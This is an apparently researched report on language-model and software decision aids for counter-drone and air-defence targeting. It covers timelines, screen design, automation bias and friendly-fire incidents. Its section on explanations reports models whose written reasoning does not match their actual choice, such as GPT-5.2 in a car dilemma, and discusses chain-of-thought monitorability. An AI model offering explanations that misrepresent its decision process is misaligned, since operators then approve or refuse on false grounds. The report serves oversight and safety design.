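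The software starts with an assignment of interceptors to targets that is either random or made by a conventional method. At each later decision, it prompts OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini with the distance and closing speed between every interceptor and every target, each target's threat level and the time until it reaches the site it is heading for, the priority of each site, and the previous assignment. The model returns a list with one target number for each interceptor. The software checks the list, asks again if it is malformed, and uses a conventional solver if errors continue or the model takes too long. An answer usually takes one to two seconds.

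In the test, ten interceptors defended three sites against ten targets on a flat map and had stopped every target by 290 seconds. Autenrieb and Ostermann report that three conventional approaches performed similarly, but give no figures for the comparison.

The test was too easy to show much about the model's judgement. The targets did not manoeuvre, every interceptor was already in the air, and the prompt instructed the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. If the first assignment came from the conventional method, a program that simply repeated it would probably have done as well. The method also still uses weights, but expresses them in words. The prompt instructs the model to prefer short distances, high closing speeds and urgent targets, and to put high-priority sites first, but leaves the exact balance to the model.

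The checks around the model are a sound idea, but one of them is questionable. If the model gives a target number that is too high, the software changes it to the highest valid one. With ten targets, "12" becomes "10", which assigns an interceptor to a target that neither the model nor a solver chose for it. A later check should catch most such cases by finding a target with no interceptor, but designers may relax that check when there are fewer interceptors than targets. It would be safer for the software to reject any answer that contains an invalid target number.

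*Large Language Model-based Optimization for Wireless Communication* (2026), a November survey of a field with similar allocation problems, is more cautious about this design. When a language model writes the solution directly, the answer may break the constraints and is not guaranteed to be the best. The survey recommends the approach where constraints are soft or a rough answer will do, and neither condition holds when the decision is whether to fire a missile over a town.

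### How much to let the model decide

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, October 2026) reports a stronger test, in which language models made the decisions on both sides. Four simulated defenders protected an area for 40 seconds against two or four intruders. In one design, a single model assigned a task to every defender, much as in the 2025 study. In another, each defender had its own model, which adjusted that defender's bids for tasks, and an ordinary auction program then assigned the tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model, intruders got through in 32 per cent of runs against the first design and 15 per cent against the second.

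Ullah and colleagues then varied how much the models could change. The 15 per cent came from models that could only choose among settings the designers had written in advance. When the same low-cost model could set the weights in the bidding formula itself, and could drop an intruder, intruders got through in 53 per cent of runs. The auction still gave each task to a single defender, but the model put too little weight on watching the area, and intruders went unseen for longer.

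A stronger model handled the same freedom much better. With four intruders and perfect communications, intruders got through in 7 of 30 runs against GPT-6.1 Sol and in 23 of 30 against the low-cost model. The result therefore can't be generalized to all language models, and it is even weaker evidence about the 2025 study's gpt-4o-mini, which was small and already old by 2026. A designer has to find out how much freedom a particular model can handle.

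The simulation also paused while the models answered. The defenders made a new decision every second, but a typical answer took 2.0 seconds from the low-cost model and 5.7 seconds from the stronger one. Without the pause, the stronger model's answers would have been several decisions out of date.

When the researchers added birds and civilian drones, with a picture of each object, the stronger model lost no defenders by chasing them, while each team using the low-cost model lost 3 to 5 of its 20 defenders that way. However, both models often dismissed real intruders whose pictures looked unlike the attack drones they had seen before. A one-sentence warning in the prompt largely fixed this, but only for the stronger model. The test used only five starting positions and reference photographs, so the exact rates mean little, though the failure is still worth testing for. A simple speed check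 outside the model would have caught some of the dismissed intruders, which were flying faster than any bird or civilian drone in the simulation could.

Designers can also limit the language model to preparing the problem for a conventional optimiser. In one arrangement in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (May 2026), the model writes down the variables, constraints and aim, and a solver does the search. In *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (April 2026), a model adjusts what a radio system's optimiser aims for but cannot exceed the power limits. In a counter-drone system, the first arrangement lets people review the written constraints days before any drone appears, but if a constraint is missing, the solver will find the best plan for the wrong problem. The second keeps every plan within the limits, but a plan can obey them all and still be bad, as the 53 per cent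 figure shows.

### When the model changes

Replacing or retraining a model can change the recommendations even if the rest of the system stays the same. Babarytskyi's three training runs used identical code but gave success rates from 12 to 19 per cent. Models with the same score can also behave differently. In the tests by Ullah and colleagues, the stronger model with more freedom let intruders through as often as the low-cost model with less freedom, but it left known intruders unchased 24 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the low-cost model. An operator used to one model would find the other's recommendations strange.

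A site can reduce the risk by running a fixed version of the model on its own computers, so that a supplier can't replace it unannounced, and by retesting before it accepts a new version. It also needs to record every input and answer. Ullah and colleagues kept these records and can replay each run from the model's answers.

### Explanations that do not match the choice

Autenrieb and Ostermann present readable reasoning as an advantage of their approach, and print an example of a response the model might give. The response contains an assignment and a sentence saying that interceptors 4 and 8 have new targets, to deal sooner with the most important threat. But the assignment is identical to the previous one in the sample prompt, so neither interceptor has changed target. An operator who read only the sentence would think they were approving a change when there was none. The example may be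 an illustration rather than a logged answer, but two people who knew the system well missed the error.

A language model can explain its recommendation in writing, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning can persuade people even when it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help predict a model's decisions. They showed observers, which were also language models, a decision by one of 18 models and asked what it would decide in a similar case. Adding the model's explanation closed 11 to 37 per cent of the gap between the observers' accuracy without it and a perfect score. But in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, the explanation led every observer to the wrong prediction.

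In one of those cases, a moral dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its stated reason was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although a commander who had read that explanation would have expected it to let the car continue straight again.

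The results, from February 2026, suggest that explanations carry information about a model's choices, but that an operator can't tell which ones are misleading. Newer models may do better, but buyers have little evidence either way. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found in November that no leading developer published a comprehensive set of tests of whether written reasoning matches the model's actual reasoning, although Anthropic and OpenAI published some.

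Testers can check an explanation of a model's answer by changing the factor it names and seeing whether the answer changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Would this change your answer?* In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, and the researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading it. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 attempts. None of the three tools they tried for reading a model's internal activity helped a second model predict the results of such experiments.

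The same check would work on a recommender. If it ranks the gun last "because the line of fire crosses a road", testers can remove the road from the input and run the recommender again. If the gun stays last, the road was not the deciding reason, or not the only one. Testers can repeat this thousands of times before a system goes into service, but an operator with two minutes to decide doesn't have time for that.

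An optimiser doesn't have this problem, because its calculation is the reason for its choice, and software can put the actual numbers into a sentence such as "jammer 31, missile 40". A language model could still help by finding the relevant orders. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes a tool that answers pilots' questions from manuals without an internet connection. In October 2026, three Brazilian fighter pilots rated its answers to five questions at 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5 on average, and said that its search for relevant passages most needed improvement. Three pilots' ratings do not establish accuracy, but an operator can check a quoted passage of the rules of engagement against the original, which isn't possible with a model's account of its own thinking.

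*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), by four master's students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposes an aid that would develop options and predict the consequences of each. Neither Palmas's policy nor the 2025 language-model planner gives the operator such forecasts. For example, an operator might be told that an interceptor drone has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the incoming drone and that the wreckage will probably land inside the fence. Comparing forecasts like this with the results of enough exercises would show how accurate they are. A learned model could supply the forecasts while the formula ranks the options and the operator chooses.

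Jones and colleagues also divided the time an incoming threat allows among the steps of the defence, and used simulations to study who should decide. People decided in the low-stress case, AI assisted them in the moderate ones, and the high-stress case was fully automated. The objection to Dominicus's high-threat condition applies here too. Jones and colleagues left timing human decisions and simulating several engagements at once to future work, so their simulations can't show at what point a person becomes too slow.

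## How much time the operator has and what the screen shows

Whether a person is too slow to approve a countermeasure depends on how much time the other steps leave. Suppose a radar first detects a drone 3 kilometres away, flying straight at the base at 50 metres a second, so that it will arrive in 60 seconds. The software needs 15 seconds to establish a firm track and 10 to identify the drone, and the effector needs 20 to reach the drone and stop it. That leaves the operator at most 15 seconds to decide.

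time to decide = distance ÷ speed − tracking time − identification time − effector time

Here the operator has 60 − 15 − 10 − 20 = 15 seconds, during which the drone flies from 1,750 metres away to 1,000 metres away. In that time the operator has to notice the alert, read the recommendation, check it and press a button. The quadcopter in the air-base case flew at 15 metres a second, so the same steps would have left 155 seconds. If the radar first detects a drone flying at 50 metres a second when it is 2,250 metres away, the operator has no time.

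If five drones arrive together and one operator handles them in turn within 15 seconds, the operator has an average of 3 seconds for each. An operator who spends all 15 seconds on the first drone misses the deadline for the other four. There is also no time for a second attempt, so the defenders can't send the interceptor drone first and keep the missile in reserve.

These numbers are notional but plausible. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, write that in many high-risk cases operators may have only a few tens of seconds to detect, classify, escalate and respond. Software may be faster than assumed here. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (2021) simulated an automatic check of whether a drone has permission to fly, which took about 2.5 seconds for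 one drone, and cites software that detects and classifies a drone in 1.16 seconds. If these times replaced the notional 25 seconds, the operator would have about 36 seconds for one drone, or about 7 seconds each for five. The real gain would be smaller, because a firm track needs several radar reports and the simulation left out the time a person takes to respond.

### Ways to buy time

The most obvious way to give the operator more time is to detect the drone earlier. Dominicus blames short detection ranges for the short timelines and suggests better radars, or sensors on a mast or a tethered drone. Detecting the drone at 4 kilometres adds 20 seconds, which gives the operator 35 seconds for one drone or 7 for each of five. But the radar then covers 78 per cent more ground, so it will also pick up many more birds and passing drones. The operator gets the extra time only if the other sensors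 also have enough range. If the camera can't start identifying a drone until it is 2,000 metres away, identification ends at 1,500 metres and the operator has 10 seconds, however early the radar detected it.

A faster effector also gives the operator more time to decide. A jammer that works within 5 seconds would leave the operator 30 seconds instead of 15, so each option has its own deadline. However, a faster effector may be less likely to defeat the drone or may cause more collateral harm.

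Authorising a countermeasure in advance gives the operator more time to decide. If the operator has 15 seconds and a call to headquarters for permission takes 10, only 5 remain. A commander could remove the need for the call by authorising nets in advance against any unlisted drone inside the fence. But an order written last week can't take into account what the commander knows today, such as that a police drone is searching for a missing child.

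A commander can also authorise the launch in advance but leave the decision to strike to the operator. Suppose the interceptor drone takes off as soon as the track is firm, flies alongside the target and needs 5 seconds to strike. The operator then has 30 seconds after identification instead of 15. This works only if the interceptor can keep up with the target, and it lets the target come within 250 metres of the base. The interceptor may also be following a harmless drone when a dangerous one appears.

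With grouped approval, one button covers all five drones, so the operator has the full 15 seconds for the group. However, the group may include a harmless drone. If each of the five has a 95 per cent chance of being hostile and the errors are independent, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one is harmless. Errors may also share a cause. If an agency forgot to report its flights, all five could be friendly. The software can reduce the risk of including a single harmless drone by grouping only drones with the same type, behaviour and evidence. If four drones match and one doesn't, the operator has two decisions and 7.5 seconds for each.

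A second operator would raise the time per drone from 3 seconds to 6 if the two don't need to consult each other. But Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* for involving as few people as possible in such decisions, because people tend to feel less responsible for a shared task.

### Ways to present the decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a ten-level scale of automation that researchers still use. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it acts only if a person approves (human in the loop), and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time (human on the loop). From level 7 upwards it acts without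 waiting for a person, and at level 10 people have no part in the decision. The scale applies separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a counter-drone system could track drones almost without help and still need a person to approve every shot.

Levels 2 to 4 describe what the screen offers, and levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. Designers can mostly make these two choices separately. To compare the combinations, suppose an operator needs 3 seconds to read an option and the main reason for it, 5 seconds to check the camera image and 2 seconds to answer.

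| What the operator gets | Time needed | What fits into 15 seconds | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation, approval required | 10 s | Everything | Nothing fires |
| Ranked list of three, approval required | 16 s | The first two options and the image | Nothing fires |
| Three options without a ranking, approval required | 16 s, plus time to compare | The image and two options, but no full comparison | Nothing fires |
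| One recommendation, action unless vetoed | 10 s | Everything | The effector fires |

A single recommendation is the quickest to check, but an operator who rejects it has to look for an alternative. A ranked list already shows one. An unranked list leaves the operator to compare the options, which is reasonable with 155 seconds and a slow quadcopter but not with 15 seconds. It also can't be used in a system that acts unless the operator vetoes, because the software has no first choice to carry out. For fast drones, the best compromise is probably one recommendation with the runner-up beneath it.

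None of the four formats works with 3 seconds per drone, because the operator can read one line or glance at an image but then has no time left to answer. If the system must wait for approval, most of the five drones will get through. If it acts unless vetoed, it will fire at all five without the operator checking any of them.

The contents of the list matter as well as its order. St. John (1998), in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool*, showed 16 US Navy officers printed screens of air-defence situations and gave them up to 15 seconds to respond to each. One version listed every response, from watching the aircraft to engaging it. Another listed only the responses suited to the type of aircraft, which were five cautious ones for probable airliners and civilian helicopters. With either list, the officers could order any response or none, but they responded to the civilian aircraft more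 aggressively when they saw the full list. Their ratings of how threatening the aircraft were did not change, so St. John concluded that the list directed their attention without changing their view of the situation.

A third version showed the full list and marked the suitable responses in colour. The colours had little effect, as the officers' choices were closer to those they made with the unmarked full list. The study was small and used still images, and the lists made no difference for probable enemy aircraft, although they had in an earlier experiment. But it suggests that people are more likely to choose a forceful option just because it is on the screen, which is one more reason to list "keep watching" beside it.

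### When nobody answers

In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Cummings, the operators lacked training for the job and had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, on displays that were confusing and often wrong.

An operator with a veto also faces a difficult decision about when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, took air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers through a planned system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would handle only the exceptions. If controllers step in early, they have little evidence that anything is wrong, and if they wait for the evidence, they have little time left to fix it. A counter-drone operator with a ten-second countdown has the same difficulty, because an image showing that the drone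 is friendly may not arrive until the ninth second.

The better default depends on the effector and on the chance that the track is hostile. In the earlier single-drone example, the missile cut the expected loss from a hostile drone from 100 points to 40, a saving of 60. Suppose that firing it at something harmless costs 300 points, including the debris and the missile itself. If h is the chance that the track is hostile, firing by default is better only when

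60 × h > 300 × (1 − h)

which means that h must be above 0.83. The interceptor drone with its net saves 54 points against a hostile drone, and catching a harmless one might cost only 20, so its threshold is 0.27. The quadcopter, with an h of 0.56, should therefore get the net by default but not the missile. If the object might be a crewed aircraft, a wrong shot could cost 100,000 points, and the missile's threshold rises above 0.999. Identification is rarely that certain. The thresholds support acting by default with low-risk effectors, as Dominicus suggested.

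If a system requires human approval and the operator misses the deadline, the software could still sound the alarm that sends people to shelter, which does little harm if the drone turns out to be friendly. It could also pass the decision to a second operator or offer a faster effector, such as the jammer, whose deadline is 15 seconds later. The jammer would need its own approval, and the button for it should not respond for the first second or so, in case the operator is still pressing to approve the interceptor.

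### What a useful screen shows

People read about four words a second. If checking the image takes 5 of the 15 seconds and answering takes 2, the operator has 8 seconds for text, or about 30 words. A notional screen might read:

For example, the screen might recommend sending an interceptor drone with a net and give the operator 12 seconds to decide. It would show that a bomb is visible on the drone and that the drone matches no listed flight, but also that the flight list is 26 hours old. It would list a jammer as the second choice and note that no radio signal has been detected from the drone. It would also show that debris is expected to fall inside the fence, and that the operator could watch for 8 more seconds instead of acting immediately.

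Operators often don't have time to read longer explanations when they need them most. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people who supervised several drones at once complained that too many events came up together, and one had time to read the details for only a single drone.

The evidence comes first because the operator can check it against the image. A US Navy prototype showed the evidence most fully. The Navy started the research after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Cummings notes that the ship's display did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times, and they believed it was descending towards them when it was climbing. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly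 and colleagues, 1996) describes a panel that lists the evidence for and against the current assessment, what is unknown, and what a commander has to assume to accept the assessment. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat may mean assuming that it carries a weapon, and the commander could send another aircraft to check.

Designers are most tempted to leave out the evidence against a recommendation, because it makes the recommendation look weaker. That evidence is also what an operator most needs in order to refuse. On the example screen, the evidence against is that the flight list is 26 hours old, which makes "no listed flight" less reliable.

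The operator needs to know how old each item on the screen is, because a drone flying at 50 metres a second moves 200 metres in 4 seconds. Morrison and colleagues showed how long ago an alert occurred instead of its clock time, so the operator doesn't have to work it out. Doroftei and colleagues recommend symbols that fade as the data get older. They also found that shapes showing the possible error in a position, and simple confidence badges, were easier to interpret than numbers in a submenu.

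The screen should show why the system ranked its second option lower. If it shows "Jammer (no radio signal)", an operator who has just heard the drone's radio link on another receiver can switch to the jammer at once. A score alone would not give the operator enough information to do that. The note on collateral damage needs to cover only the recommended effector. For the option to keep watching, the screen should show how long the operator can wait and what the operator gives up by waiting, since waiting 15 seconds rules out the interceptor but not the jammer.

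Sites also differ in what they are legally allowed to do. Doroftei and colleagues note that most EU countries let authorised sites detect drones but allow only the military or specialised police to stop them. An airport's screen should therefore not offer a jammer that the airport isn't allowed to use. The most useful top option could be a call to the police with the drone's position already filled in.

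The operator first has to be looking at the right track. In *Securing the Skies*, Oo, Dove and colleagues (2025) worked with Northrop Grumman on changes to FAAD C2, the US command software described earlier. One change automatically opens the details of the most dangerous track, and another lists the remaining ammunition so that operators don't have to remember it. The proposed trigger for opening a track was speed above a threshold and a course towards the base, which would miss a hovering drone, as the simple priority score did. The tests included how long operators took to decide to fire, and the software scored better overall with all the changes than without them. However, the overall score depends on weights the team chose, and nobody had tried the full set of changes in the field.

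Other studies support this. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), 25 military students did better in a simulated command task when the display drew their attention to critical changes they had missed. Morrison and colleagues had eight expert Navy teams run two scenarios with their prototype and two without. With the prototype, the teams identified more of the critical contacts early, took more defensive actions against imminent threats and needed fewer conversations to clarify the situation. This is good evidence for the display as a whole, but the researchers could not test its panels separately, so it is unknown how much the list of evidence contributed. Doroftei and colleagues draw on trials of many vendors' systems but publish no measurements, so their checklist is closer to advice from experience than to a test result.

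The studies also conflict on whether items on the screen should move when priorities change. The Navy prototype kept a row of buttons for the most important tracks in order of priority, and the buttons moved when the order changed, to catch the operator's eye. Doroftei and colleagues want the labels of the top threats to stay still when the screen gets busy. Keeping them still is safer, for the same reason that near-tied options shouldn't keep switching places, and a change of colour can show that the priority has changed. Some of Doroftei and colleagues' other advice suits slower events. For instance, replaying the last 15 to 30 seconds would use up all the time the operator has to decide.

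### Whether approval in seconds means anything

An approval works as a check only if the operator could find a mistake and would then refuse. With 3 seconds for each drone, the operator can't find mistakes and will approve right and wrong recommendations alike. In practice the software decides, and the approval adds only a delay and a record of who gave it. Whatever its legal status, the approval doesn't protect anyone from a wrong identification. Cummings adds that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", which distances people from the harm they cause and lets them feel that the machine is responsible.

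A common argument is that people can exercise their judgement before a drone appears. Weeks ahead, a commander can decide in which zones the system may act, with which effectors, above what speed and at what distance from crewed aircraft. The commander has hours for this and can consult maps, lawyers and neighbours' complaints about earlier exercises. On this view, an operator who presses the button only confirms that the case fits a decision already made.

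How much earlier the human decision is made matters, because moving it one step earlier within the same minute gains nothing. Grigoraș and Mușat would move it only as far as identification. In the notional case, identification takes 10 seconds, so the person confirming it would have less time than the person approving the shot.

Setting limits weeks ahead gains time, but such limits share the weakness of the 2018 collateral check, which couldn't allow for temporary changes on the ground. Authorisations should therefore expire, perhaps at the end of each shift, and rest on conditions that somebody can check on the day. The operator then has to judge only whether anything has changed since the commander set the rules, which takes less time than judging the whole case from the beginning.

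Much of that question is also the same for all five drones, so the operator has to check only once whether the road is clear, whether the flight list is current and whether a helicopter is nearby. If the first radar contact triggers an alert, the operator can do this during the 25 seconds that the software spends on tracking and identification, and use the last 15 to consider anything unusual about a particular drone. Alerting this early also produces more alerts about birds.

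This doesn't help when the doubt is about one of the five drones, such as whether the third belongs to the police. Neither a preset rule nor 3 seconds of review can settle that. The software can leave that drone out of the group and recommend using the net or continuing to watch it. If a site still wants to use missiles at that pace, it should limit them as strictly as it would in a fully automatic system, because the operator will have no real chance to stop a wrong shot.

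## How people respond to a machine's recommendation

An operator with plenty of time can still approve a wrong recommendation. Suppose the air base's software recommends sending the interceptor drone after a quadcopter that belongs to the police. The camera image shows police markings and the operator has 155 seconds to look at it, but the software has been right all week, so the operator approves after four seconds. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing when it gives none, without checking the evidence. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

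| What the software shows | What is really there | What the operator wrongly does | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send the net" | A police drone | Approves | Error of commission |
| An empty list | An armed drone | Nothing | Error of omission |
| "Send the net" | An armed drone | Refuses | Algorithm aversion |

Reducing one of these errors can increase another. If a trainer tells operators that the software often mistakes police drones for hostile ones, they will probably approve fewer wrong recommendations but also refuse more right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, therefore uses a definition of appropriate reliance that covers both errors: the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

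How often an operator accepts recommendations doesn't measure how well they tell right ones from wrong ones. Suppose the software is right in 90 of 100 recommendations. An operator who refuses only the 10 wrong ones accepts 90 per cent. An operator who refuses 10 at random also accepts 90 per cent, but on average approves 9 of the 10 wrong recommendations and refuses 9 right ones.

### Experiments with wrong advice

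The best recent experiment on people in military training is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most test rounds, after the cadet answered, advice appeared that was supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. About half of the advice was wrong. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

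In the five easier rounds, a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent, but these shares seem to be out of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. For only the rounds with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI estimates that the cadets switched in 8.3 per cent and the public in 18.2 per cent.

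These figures underestimate how persuasive the wrong advice was. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could change the minds only of participants whose first answer was right, because the others already agreed with it. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, then among participants who started with the right answer, wrong advice changed the minds of roughly one in nine cadets and about one in three members of the public.

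Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that this error is far more common than following bad advice. The figure is probably much too high. The advice was right in only about half the rounds, so the cadets would have had to reject it about nine times in ten when it was right. In most of the rounds with correct advice, they should already have had the right answer. The count therefore seems to include people who agreed with the advice from the start and kept their answer, so it doesn't show how often people refuse good advice.

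The experiment gives clearer evidence about labels. Some advisers were described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and others as still being tested. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with an adviser described as tested and 4.6 per cent with one still being tested, while the public's rates were nearly the same (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better judged. However, the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either label, so the cadets gained nothing here by relying on the labels, although it is sensible to trust a tested system more. An operator told that a recommender is "extensively tested" will probably follow it more readily, even if the tests did not include the drones that fly near that site.

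The cadets followed an AI and a human analyst almost equally often (6.5 and 6.1 per cent), so part of what researchers call automation bias may be a response to advice in general. This matters for counter-drone teams because much of what an operator hears comes from colleagues.

Several things limit how far the results apply to real operators. The cadets had not yet commanded anyone, fewer than half of those invited took part, and their reward was a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course marks. They took the test three years after the public did and were much better at the practice task. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove West Point's training made the difference.

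The advice was also far less accurate than a usable recommender's would be, and people might trust a better system too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 199 correct recommendations in a row may no longer be checking when the 200th is wrong.

The earlier survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The samples were representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. According to the West Point paper, the survey found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are more confident than they should be. If the same is true of operators, a half-day introduction to AI could leave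 them trusting a recommender more than they should. The survey provides little evidence about experts, however, because only 25 of the 9,000 adults answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

Horowitz and Kahn also mention research in which people trusted algorithms less as the stakes rose. A survey in which nobody can die might therefore overstate how readily an operator would approve a missile launch. Time pressure has the opposite effect, and a real attack would involve both high stakes and time pressure. An experiment on a survey panel cannot establish which would affect the operator more.

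Imperfect automation can also impair professionals' performance. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, tested air traffic controllers with software that warned them when aircraft were on conflicting courses. The controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable software than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the software was imperfect. After using the imperfect version, they also felt more confident about working without the software. This suggests they had noticed its mistakes, though that did not prevent the drop in performance.

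### When the machine is silent

Errors of omission are harder to study. Neither aircraft experiment could measure them, because participants had to give an answer for every picture before they saw advice. A counter-drone operator, by contrast, may watch an empty screen for hours with nothing to prompt an answer.

In the air traffic study, controllers tended to do worse with software that missed conflicts than with software that raised false alarms, although the difference was marginal. This makes sense, because a controller can check a false alarm and see that nothing is wrong, but a miss gives them no reason to look.

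Experience may not help much either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely to make errors of omission than inexperienced ones. But among radiologists reading mammograms, the less experienced were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. Perhaps experience helps people spot bad advice but also makes them less likely to check for themselves when the system gives no advice, though two studies from different professions aren't enough to establish this.

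A system can also fail to show that an aircraft is friendly, as in the loss of a US Navy jet on 21 December 2024. Shortly before midnight GMT, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s from the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two crew members of one jet ejected before the missile exploded, and the other missile passed a plane-length or two behind its target. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, both jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that two systems were working: the data link between the ships and aircraft, and the equipment that asks an aircraft for a coded reply. Both had been failing for weeks, and the data link had been down for about three hours that evening.

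The crew apparently took the lack of a friendly signal as evidence that the jets were not friendly, but a broken system gives no signal either. An outdated flight list can mislead a crew in the same way. A recommender could show when it last received a valid reply from any aircraft and warn the operator if that was hours ago.

People on the ship also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found over-reliance on the ship's technology throughout the chain of command, but put most of the blame on the captain. They concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given the "totality of information" available to the crew. The crew therefore had evidence for a different decision, but nobody pressed it on the captain. The Navy listed a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes.

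### The Patriot losses of 2003

The best-documented case of air-defence crews acting on wrong software classifications is from the Iraq war, when US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, investigated Patriot's performance. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, which Patriot crews could shoot at in self-defence. It had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

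The board found that the crews' procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained them to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation is deadly. In this war, Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that had already identified a weakness in training. Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

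Operators approving a recommendation to shoot need to know how often such recommendations are right. If they judge the system by how often its labels are right, they will trust it too much. Patriot engaged all nine missiles during the war, eight with confirmed success and the ninth probably so, but it also engaged two friendly aircraft. With 41,000 sorties flown, that was about one error per 20,000 sorties, and a crew could have watched the screen for the whole war without seeing a mistake. But the two errors made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

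John Hawley, a psychologist at the same laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust its automatic mode, in which the system fires unless somebody stops it, and cut the training and experience of its crews. Hawley had warned of the danger in an unpublished paper in 1992. He is not a neutral witness, because his warning came true, but the Defense Science Board, which had no such stake, describes the same training.

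Patriot shot down the F/A-18 even though commanders had added a check before launch. After the system shot down the Tornado, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing, but the software stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

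Automation bias only partly explains this case. People believed the false track, but the director never approved a shot. The director either didn't know or, under pressure, didn't remember that the order would fire the weapon. Teaching crews to doubt the software might have helped, but a more direct remedy is to make sure that an order to prepare a weapon can't also fire it.

A counter-drone system with a human on the loop could fail in the same way. Suppose a commander grounds the interceptor drones as a precaution but leaves the software in the mode that launches when a countdown ends. When an operator makes the interceptors available again, the software could immediately launch one because a countdown expired a minute earlier. Whenever somebody changes its settings or grounds an effector, the software should cancel every pending launch and require a new countdown or a new approval before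 launching.

After the second loss the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to ask permission to engage a ballistic missile, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. It fired no more missiles, and luckily no more enemy missiles arrived.

Later changes to Patriot were more measured. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the identification equipment, which had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and giving operators more control. In December 2004 the U.S. Army reported changes to hardware, software and procedures. According to Hawley, the Army added checks to the chain of decisions before a launch, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much. None of these accounts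 measures whether crews now catch more mistakes, so Patriot is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that any particular change fixes it.

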